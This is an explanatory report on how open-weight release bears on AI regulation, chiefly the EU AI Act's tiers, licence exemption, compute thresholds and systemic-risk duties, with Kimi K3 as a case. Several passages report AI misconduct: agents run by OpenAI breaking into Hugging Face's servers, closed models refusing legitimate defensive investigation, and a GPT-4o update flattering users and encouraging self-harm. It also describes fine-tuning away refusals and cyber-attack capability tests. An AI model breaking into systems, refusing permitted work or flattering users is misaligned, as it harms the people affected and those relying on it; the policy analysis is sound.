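# Open-weight release as a reason for stricter or lighter AI regulation

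## What changes when a model's weights are released

Open-weight release means publishing a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Some governments sort advanced AI models into classes and attach heavier duties to the more dangerous ones, so they have to decide how release should affect a model's class. People draw opposite conclusions from the same facts about what a developer releases. One argument is that the model should be in a stricter class, because its developer can no longer stop people from misusing it or recall a copy. The other is that it should be in a lighter one, because outsiders can study, adapt and run it without asking anyone.

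### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

A language model is a very large calculation. Text enters as numbers, the model multiplies and adds those numbers in a fixed pattern, and software turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output, and saves them as a file. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, stress that training is very expensive but its product is easy to copy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the technical name for weights and a few related numbers). The whole package is 1.56 terabytes, according to Webster and Xu in *Kimi's Tightrope*, and fits on a single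 consumer hard drive.

The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer controls, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. In the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper. He said that some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home.

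Releasing a model's weights lets users keep their data private. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on a machine with no internet connection and give it medical records or trade secrets without any outside company seeing the requests. This also means that no outside company can monitor the requests for misuse.

Releasing a model's weights also affects its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that scan what users type and what the model answers, and block what looks harmful. Both kinds apply to customers of a hosted service, but someone who downloads the model can run it without the separate programs. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) call this trivial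 for anyone who holds the model.

Safeguards built into the model take slightly more work to remove. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. People fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model a language with few speakers or a law firm's vocabulary. They can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. Anyone who has altered a model can then share that version, so others don't have to repeat the work.

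Releasing a model's weights also lets researchers examine its internal workings. Some research on how models arrive at their answers requires the parameters, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

Hardware limits who can run a released model. Kimi K3 is far too big for an ordinary PC, and Moonshot AI recommends a cluster of 64 or more AI chips in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the very largest open models is mainly a concern with well-funded actors. But a person without a cluster can rent access from somebody who has one. On the day the weights came out, the programmer Simon Willison found seven companies already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, as he reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Each host decides how closely to monitor its users.

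### The steps between a private model and a fully published one

Open and closed are the ends of a range. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) splits the downloadable end further, because a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the training data or the code. A slightly different division is useful for regulators, based on which powers the developer keeps at each step.

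| Release option | Monitor use | Block a user | Update the model | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, including customers' training data | Yes | Yes, but customers must redo their own changes | Yes |
| Weights for vetted users | Only through what recipients report | Only by refusing further deliveries or enforcing a contract | Only if recipients install the new version | Only if recipients delete their copies |
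| Public weights, restrictive licence | No | Only by legal action over a breach | Only if users choose the new version | No |
| Public weights, free licence | No | No | Only if users choose the new version | No |
| Weights, training data and code | No | No | Only if users choose the new version | No |

An incident in April 2025 shows the value of the powers in the upper rows. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its ChatGPT service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed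 or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

A hosting company's control is also incomplete. Tse and colleagues concede that a provider sees little of what customers do with the answers. Hosted fine-tuning weakens control further, because the customer supplies training data and gets a changed model in return, though it still runs on the developer's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a closed model through this kind of service. The developer can still find and delete the altered version, which it could not do if the customer had downloaded the weights.

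The biggest change comes at the fourth row of the table, where the weights leave the developer's own systems. A developer that gives weights to chosen laboratories knows who has them and can hold those laboratories to a contract. But every power in the table then depends on somebody else's cooperation, and a single leak makes the release public. Some developers instead release a model in stages. Moonshot offered K3 only as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Casper and colleagues favour staged releases of this sort because a developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its mind. Moonshot had only eleven days to watch, however, and had announced the date of the weight release at the start.

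Once a model's weights are public, its developer can control their use only through the licence. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, with two main exceptions. A business that sells direct access to models must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use. The licence requires users to obey the law but lists no other forbidden uses, so its restrictions are there to earn money and recognition. They may also help governments control the model. Webster and Xu observe that cloud companies now need a contract with Moonshot, and that a government wishing to block the model could act against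 the contract more easily than against a download.

Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce because the developer cannot see breaches. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users worked with models from Meta, the American technology company, although Meta's licence prohibited it. A developer that chooses a free licence gives up even the legal claim against such users, and under the EU AI Act, whether a model qualifies for an exemption depends on whether its licence is free.

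The last row adds the training data and code. Without them, outsiders can alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or fully check what went into it. Most developers of leading open-weight models don't release all of this, and neither did Moonshot. It published a 47-page technical report, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, but withheld the complete training data, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. "Open source" is therefore a poor name for K3. Moonshot itself writes "open weight", a choice Willison approves of, while CBS News counts Kimi as both. The disagreement hardly matters for control over the model, because anyone who has the weights can run and change them, whatever else the developer published.

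A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. Removing the file from the main download sites makes it harder to find, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

### Regulatory tiers, and why release is an odd criterion for them

A regulatory tier is a class of models or developers with the same set of duties. Lower tiers may require only documentation, while higher ones can add testing for dangerous abilities, reports to an authority or protection of the weights against theft. The EU AI Act has an upper tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January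 2025.

Those figures measure training compute, the number of additions, multiplications and similar steps used to train a model, abbreviated as FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that compute tracks performance, with occasional surprising leaps, and so helps identify the models that deserve a closer look. A developer can also calculate this number before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large initial training run, because a regulator would otherwise have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning.

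A fixed compute threshold has two weaknesses. The first is that it covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models, dates the first model above 10^26 operations to February 2025 and projects around 30 by the start of 2027. The second is that developers get more out of each operation over time, a problem the law firm Cravath (2026) raises about compute thresholds in general. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about two and a half times as much from its compute as its predecessor did. If that is right, a model trained with compute just under the threshold today can do what required compute well over it a generation earlier.

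Regulators can instead test what a model does. The British and American government institutes for AI security tested Kimi K3 this way and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, while K3 was still a hosted service and its weights had not been released. In one exercise, the model had to attack a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the chain in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so these results are evidence about small, badly protected systems. In a second exercise, the models had to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The most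 serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target, which K3 achieved in none of 41 cases and the strongest models achieved in about 20.

A tier based on tested capability would therefore place K3 below the leading closed models. However, the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public uses those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting offensive work during the tests. So this ranking of raw ability does not show which model would give an ordinary attacker more help.

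Reach is the other common criterion. Cravath lists the number of users, revenue and how people use a model, alongside capability and size. Reach is easy to measure for a hosted service because the provider can count accounts. For an open-weight model, a regulator can count downloads, but one download may serve one hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Casper and colleagues say that the difficulty of tracking how open-weight models spread and how people use them is an obstacle to studying their risks.

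Weight release differs from these measures because by itself it does not indicate how much a model can do. Kimi K3 was a hosted service on 26 July 2026 and a download on 27 July. Its training compute and test scores stayed the same, but the release changed who could hold the model and who could interfere with its use. A threshold on compute or capability has an obvious direction, since a larger number suggests a more dangerous model. Release has no obvious direction because it removes some protections and creates some benefits. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* adds that each component of a model can be open or restricted to varying degrees, so a law would have to define release before using it. To turn release into a tier, a legislator needs an argument for whether it justifies stricter or lighter rules, and two such arguments are in circulation.

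The first argument is for stricter rules. Regulatory tiers exist to match duties to risk, and risk depends on the safeguards against misuse. A hosted model has filters, account checks and staff who look for abuse, and it can be switched off. None of these safeguards is reliable after the weights are released. Tse and colleagues therefore reason that the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to harm in an open-weight model, and that precautions should start at a lower level of ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards in place, and it puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones. Nor can anyone correct a mistaken release later. On this reasoning, a model like K3, which once completed a simulated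 network attack, should meet stricter requirements than an equally capable hosted model, and should meet them before its weights are released.

Another argument favours lighter regulation, because releasing weights has benefits that a closed model cannot provide. Outsiders can check the developer's claims, universities can do safety research on strong models, small firms can compete without training their own, and hospitals or ministries can keep their data on their own systems. Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions when demand for K3 exceeded its computing capacity, three days after the launch according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The planned release of the weights offered other organisations a way to host the model themselves. Open weights also help defenders. After agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for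 sharing models, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because closed ones misclassified the work as an attack and refused it. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, cited such defensive uses and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. On this argument, some regulatory duties compensate for secrecy, so they should be lighter for a developer that has given it up. Heavy duties on release would also push developers to keep their models closed, and the public would lose the benefits of release along with the risks.

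## Classifying an open-weight model under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that releases a model openly can have fewer duties than one that keeps its model closed, provided the model stays below a certain level of size and ability. The duties depend on whether the model is general-purpose, whether its licence is free and open-source, whether the developer has published the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model, and whether the model presents systemic risk. Open release does not reduce the duties for a model that presents systemic risk, so the developer of a very large model could sensibly check that first.

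The Act's numbered articles contain the binding rules. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and has said it will follow the guidelines when it does. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

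### Whether the model is general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Because this definition gives developers nothing to measure, the Commission offers a test. It normally regards a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a written description. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about that much compute. The presumption of systemic risk begins at 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many.

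The test is only indicative. A speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 operations generates language and is well over the 10^23 threshold, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose because it does only one narrow job. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is broadly capable. The Commission raised the threshold to its current level after a public consultation, because the smaller models among its earlier examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not think the Act should target them.

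These rules also cover models that are given away. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and under Article 3(10) a developer can supply a model commercially without charging for it. The Commission counts a first upload to a public repository, for download in the EU, as placing the model on the market. The "provider", which has the legal duties, is the developer that uploaded the model, not the company that runs the repository. This also applies to developers outside the EU, such as Moonshot AI.

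A foreign developer can try to stay outside the Act by clearly excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. With this exclusion, the model would probably also lose its free licence status. The Commission wants a free licence to open the model to anyone interested, and gives country of origin as an example of an unfair reason for refusing access.

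### What the licence has to allow

The exemption for open models is in Article 53(2). The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, summarises it as two conditions: the model must be open source, and it must not present systemic risk. The term "open source" causes most of the drafting difficulty. Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution" of the model, and the exemption fails if any of these rights is missing.

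Access means anyone can obtain the model without paying. The developer may check who users are for safety reasons, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly. A free licence could therefore allow an identity check before download, but it could not limit the weights to a few chosen laboratories. Usage means the developer does not use its intellectual property to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. People must also be able to alter the model and pass on the result. The developer may require credit, and may require altered versions to carry the same or comparable terms. Without the second requirement, someone can build a closed commercial product on the model.

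The Commission names four kinds of clause that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing on the model or parts of it;
- a condition that applies once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Under the Commission's test, a free licence should generally permit use for any purpose, but the developer may restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative's definition for software is stricter on this point, because it rules out any ban on a field of use. A clause against designing weapons would probably pass the Commission's test, but a long list of forbidden uses with little connection to public safety would be harder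 to defend.

The Commission also looks at how the developer makes money. A model loses the exemption if the developer charges companies but not academics, or charges for use above a certain scale. It also loses the exemption if users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access, or if it is available only on the developer's own website, where users must pay or watch advertisements. Requiring personal data for access also counts as a charge, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing from it. Developers can still sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version alongside the free model. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

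Kimi K3's licence fails this test because Moonshot requires larger businesses that sell direct access to models to sign a separate agreement, which is a commercial licence for a particular use. The licence also requires very large products to display the name "Kimi K3", but this is closer to ordinary credit and might have been acceptable alone. Few companies will ever be large enough for either clause to affect them. The separate agreement still removes Moonshot's exemption entirely, because the exemption applies to the developer and covers the model as a whole.

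### What the developer has to publish

Besides a free licence, Article 53(2) requires the parameters, "including the weights", to be publicly available together with information on the model's architecture and usage. The Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and its limits, and to explain the technical means for building the model into other software. A developer can keep the training data secret and still qualify.

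This condition delays the exemption for staged releases. The duties begin when the model first becomes available in the EU, even if only as a hosted service. The weights are not yet public at that stage, so on the wording of Article 53(2) the exemption does not apply. Even if Moonshot had chosen a free licence for K3, it would have owed the full documentation for the eleven days before it released the weights. It would also have needed a representative in the EU before the launch, whom it could have dismissed when the weights came out. Both points assume that K3 does not present systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights on the first day avoids both requirements, but gives up the chance to watch for problems first.

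### What the exemption removes and what it leaves

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. Under point (a), the provider must write technical documentation that includes how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the authorities on request. Under point (b), it must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Under point (c), it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. Under point (d), it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

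The exemption removes the duties in points (a) and (b). Article 54(6) also frees a developer based outside the EU from appointing an authorised representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, and must cooperate with the Commission and national authorities under Article 53(3). The Commission can still request information or evaluate the model.

Recital 102 of the AI Act gives two reasons for the exemption: free models support research, innovation and growth, and a developer that has published its weights and the accompanying information has already been transparent. Recital 104 explains why the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright.

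That reasoning fits point (b) better than point (a). A company that wants to build on an open model can download it, read the usage information and try it out. But the weights do not show what tests the developer ran before release, or which results worried it. An authority has to use its other powers to find that out. This may not matter much for a small model, and the exemption at least matches its stated purpose, since it lifts only disclosure duties.

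A separate exemption, in Article 2(12), takes AI systems released under free and open-source licences out of the Act unless they are high-risk, engage in practices banned by Article 5, or have transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. A system is the finished application, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component inside it. An open-source spam filter is therefore outside the Act, but an open-source program for ranking job applicants would usually be high-risk and stay inside it, and an open-source chatbot generally has to comply with Article 50. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, calls this exemption "surprisingly limited". The exemption does not cover a general-purpose model as such, whose developer has to rely on Articles 53(2) and 54(6).

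Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists one more provision, Article 25(4), which eases requirements for some suppliers of open-source components for high-risk systems. The provision expressly excludes general-purpose models.

The model exemption took shape late in the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special regime for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's negotiating position, adopted on 14 June 2023, exempted free and open-source components but not "foundation models", as large general-purpose models were then called. That July, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other organisations with an interest in open source objected and asked for duties that open developers could realistically meet. In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation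 models, open or closed. Parliament and governments reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. The final law eased the duties on open-source developers of ordinary models but, in line with Parliament's position, not on developers of the most advanced ones. The published texts don't record who proposed the final wording.

### When a model presents systemic risk

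The open-source exception in Article 53(2) "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." Under Recital 104, an open licence "should not be considered to be a sufficient reason" to exempt such a model from the duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of these models must meet every obligation whether or not the model is open-source.

A model can enter this upper tier in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The presumption at 10^25 operations applies to the first route. The European Commission's *Article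 51*, which includes the amendments in force on 27 July 2026, still has that figure, and the Commission must change it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

The 10^25 figure covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer has to add up the main training run, later fine-tuning and the compute it used to generate private training data, including data it discarded. If it builds on existing weights, it has to include the compute that produced them. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and anything else that only informed its staff. It can also leave out the training of a larger model that it "distilled" into the new one by training the new model on the larger one's outputs. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability while its counted compute stays low. The estimate only needs to be accurate to within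 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the threshold.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run starts. Article 52(2) lets the developer argue in the notification that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model leaves the upper tier and, if released under a free licence, would presumably qualify for the exemption again.

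The Commission will judge whether a model is among "the most advanced models" by comparing it with the leading models at the time of notification. It will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, its test scores, and anything else that affects its abilities. Open-weight developers that trail the best closed models therefore have a better case against systemic-risk classification than the leaders do, and their case gets stronger as the leaders move ahead. This result is strange because releasing a model's weights cannot be reversed, and the model remains just as able to help an attacker after a stronger one appears. However, the harm its release adds may shrink if attackers have other options.

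The Commission will not accept safeguards, such as filters or trained refusals, as grounds for removing a model from the upper tier. In its view, the risk is still there, and the safeguards are part of how the developer must manage it. A hosted model with excellent filters and an open-weight model with none therefore get the same classification if their capabilities are equal. The open model's lack of safeguards is not a reason to classify it higher, because the closed model gets no credit for having them.

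### Release in the designation criteria and in the recitals

To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The remaining criteria concern test results, autonomy, access to tools, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users, and no criterion concerns publication of the weights.

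The criteria for reach could even favour an open model. Annex XIII presumes a high market impact once a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Businesses register for a hosted service but can usually download weights without registering with the developer, so an open-weight model could spread to far more companies without triggering the presumption. The Commission could still conclude from other evidence that the model's reach is large, but it would have to collect that evidence itself.

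The Commission could also add weight release to the criteria in Annex XIII. This would not require a new AI Act, because under Article 52(4) the Commission may update the criteria by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission would then have to weigh release when it designates a model, but this would not put every open model in the upper tier.

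The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "release and distribution strategies, the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. Those two features distinguish an open-weight model from a closed one. But the recital does not make release a ground for classification, and it could not do so, because recitals are not binding. It becomes useful after classification, when a developer in the upper tier has to assess its model's risks and would find it hard to justify leaving out its release plans.

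Recital 112, on the two-week notification, explains that developers can know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. It adds that the information is especially important for models "planned to be released as open-source", because measures to ensure compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release. This is the Act's clearest acknowledgement that publication is irreversible in practice. But the recital does not create a separate rule for planned open releases. All developers have the same two-week deadline, and no article requires them to wait for an answer before publishing.

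The Commission's guidelines don't fill that gap. They say that a notification should contain, in particular, the estimated compute and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it, but they don't list the developer's release plans. The Commission can ask about those plans, and a developer may volunteer them. Otherwise, an official reading the notification would not learn whether the developer will publish the weights or keep them on its own servers, a difference that Recital 112 treats as important.

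The EU AI Act's binding articles reduce a developer's duties when a model is open, while concerns about openness appear only in the explanatory text. A developer can rely on Article 53(2) in court. An official who thinks a release is dangerous has to argue for a higher tier based on the model's capability or impact, because no article makes the release itself a reason for one.

### Three worked classifications

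Compute is the number on which most of this depends, and there is a common way to estimate it for a language model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which brings the total to six. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use. The formula covers the main training run, so a developer near a threshold would have to add later training and any other compute that the Commission counts.

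Take first a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, whose developer publishes the weights and the required information under a free licence:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

The model's training compute is about seven times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model and about a fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The open-source exemption therefore applies unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and must cooperate with the authorities.

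If the developer changes one clause so that companies above a certain size must negotiate a separate licence, the model loses the exemption, even though the weights are the same and anyone can still download them. The developer then has to write both sets of documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative, as it would for a closed model of the same size. The clause may weaken one of the two reasons in Recital 102, the model's contribution to growth and innovation, but it doesn't affect the other, the information the developer has published. It also has no effect on misuse, since a criminal who downloads the weights is unlikely to be deterred by terms for large companies. In the lower tier, the licence test therefore depends on how permissive the developer's terms are and has little to do with how dangerous the release is.

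The third model has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the threshold. Even if the true figure were 30% lower, at about 2.7 × 10^25, it would still be well over the threshold. The model loses the exemption whatever its licence, unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced.

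| Duty | 8 billion parameters, free licence | 8 billion parameters, large companies excluded | 405 billion parameters, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative for a foreign developer, Article 54 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
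| Summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification and systemic-risk duties, Articles 52 and 55 | No | No | Yes |

### The jump at 10^25 operations

A threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute separates the first column from the last. Two models under the same free licence, one trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and the other with 10.1 × 10^24, differ in compute by about 2%, and tests would probably not detect any effect of that difference. The developer of the model below the threshold must prepare a copyright policy and a training summary. The developer of the model above it must also notify the Commission, write all the documentation, evaluate the model, manage its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse.

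When a free-licence developer's model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, the developer loses its exemption from documentation duties and takes on the systemic-risk duties at the same time. A closed developer has less to add, because it was already writing the documentation. The largest increase in obligations therefore falls on developers deciding whether to release a large model freely. This gives them a good reason to stop training slightly below the threshold, or to reach the same ability by distillation, which the official count of training compute largely misses.

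A sharp threshold lets a developer know its duties while it can still change its plans. A gradual scale based on tested ability would follow risk more closely, but the tests come later and leave more to dispute. The Act allows mistakes to be corrected in both directions, since a developer above the threshold can argue for an exception and the Commission can designate a model below it. However, a developer seeking an exception has to prove its case while it carries the duties, whereas a model below the threshold is unaffected until the Commission acts. The Commission may not hear of an open-weight model until the weights are public, and a late designation would then arrive after copies had spread. If the model were hosted instead, the developer could still add safeguards or restrict access.

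Further training can also push a model over the threshold after its weights have been released. The Commission treats a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model's life, however many versions the developer publishes. A developer could release weights freely at 9 × 10^24 operations, then continue training to 11 × 10^24, which would move the model into the upper tier when thousands of copies of the earlier version were already in circulation.

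If a different company does the extra training, the resulting model may escape classification. The Commission holds that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that takes the free model at 9 × 10^24 operations and adds another 2 × 10^24 brings the total over the systemic-risk threshold. But the addition is less than a third of the original compute, which would be 3 × 10^24. By that test the company is not a provider and has nothing to notify, and the original developer did not do the extra training.

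Removing safeguards counts as a minor change under the same test. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could still apply its broader principle and argue that removing the refusals significantly changed the systemic risk. It admits that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and describes the test as written mainly for the future.

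## Meeting the EU's systemic-risk duties after release

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models in its upper tier, so the developer of an open-weight model in that tier has the same duties as the developer of an equally capable closed model. Besides the basic duties, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission expects risk assessment and mitigation to continue throughout the model's life, including while people use it. Once the weights are public, much of that use happens on computers the developer cannot monitor.

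The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, sets out ten commitments for meeting the systemic-risk duties, each divided into numbered measures. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following these measures, while other developers must show it another way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but the Commission has accepted the code as adequate, so it is the best available guide to what Article 55 requires in practice.

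| Duty | Before release | After release | Beyond the developer's reach after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Yes, including versions without safeguards | Yes, on its own copy | Versions that others alter and keep private |
| Assess the risks | Yes | Partly, from public evidence and reports | Records of what users ask and receive |
| Mitigate the risks | Yes | Only through new versions and tools that users choose to adopt | Changes to copies people already have |
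| Report serious incidents | Yes, for incidents during development | Yes, once it learns of them | Incidents that nobody reports or traces to the model |
| Protect the weights | Yes | Not required | Protection of published copies |

### How release enters the risk assessment

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The code's list of possible risk sources, in Appendix 1.3.3, includes "release and distribution strategies", "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. Signatories commit to considering these factors when they identify risks, whereas Recital 110 is not binding. Appendix 1.2.2 also treats harm that is hard to reverse as a mark of systemic risk, but it does not mention that open-weight release is itself irreversible.

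The evaluations must show what a determined attacker could get the model to do. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and gives fine-tuning as one technique. For an open-weight model, this means testing it without its safeguards. Under Appendix 3.5, independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it resembles one already judged safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. A developer can do all this testing before release and repeat it later on its own copy.

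Keeping the assessment up to date is harder. When a signatory's reasons for accepting a model's risk no longer hold, Measure 7.6 requires it to update its report to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. This can happen when a model gains abilities through further training or new tools, and the measure is not explicitly limited to changes the developer makes. The developer could therefore have to reassess the risk because a stranger fine-tuned the model, even though it could not withdraw that version.

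The same measure leaves some doubt about which deadline applies to staged releases. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. If the assessment is out of date for some other reason, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to update it. Publishing the weights of a hosted model exposes it to more misuse but does not change the model, so a developer could argue for the looser deadline. A careful developer would cover both stages in its first report. Kimi K3's two stages were eleven days apart, with only seven working days between them, so Moonshot could not have completed a typical evaluation in that time.

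The AI Office normally receives the developer's report by the time the model reaches the market, but Measure 7.7 allows a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more working days. In the meantime, the developer must send an interim report explaining why it accepts the risk, which can leave out the evaluation results. If officials later find a fault in the results, the developer can still correct a hosted model. The results for an open-weight model could arrive three weeks after the public has the weights, and the developer can't correct copies people have already downloaded.

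### Safeguards that have to survive a download

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes attempts to fine-tune them away. The developer has to consider how it releases the model when judging whether they are robust enough. Refusal training might therefore be enough for a hosted model, where staff can also block abusive accounts, but not for a model that anyone can retrain in private.

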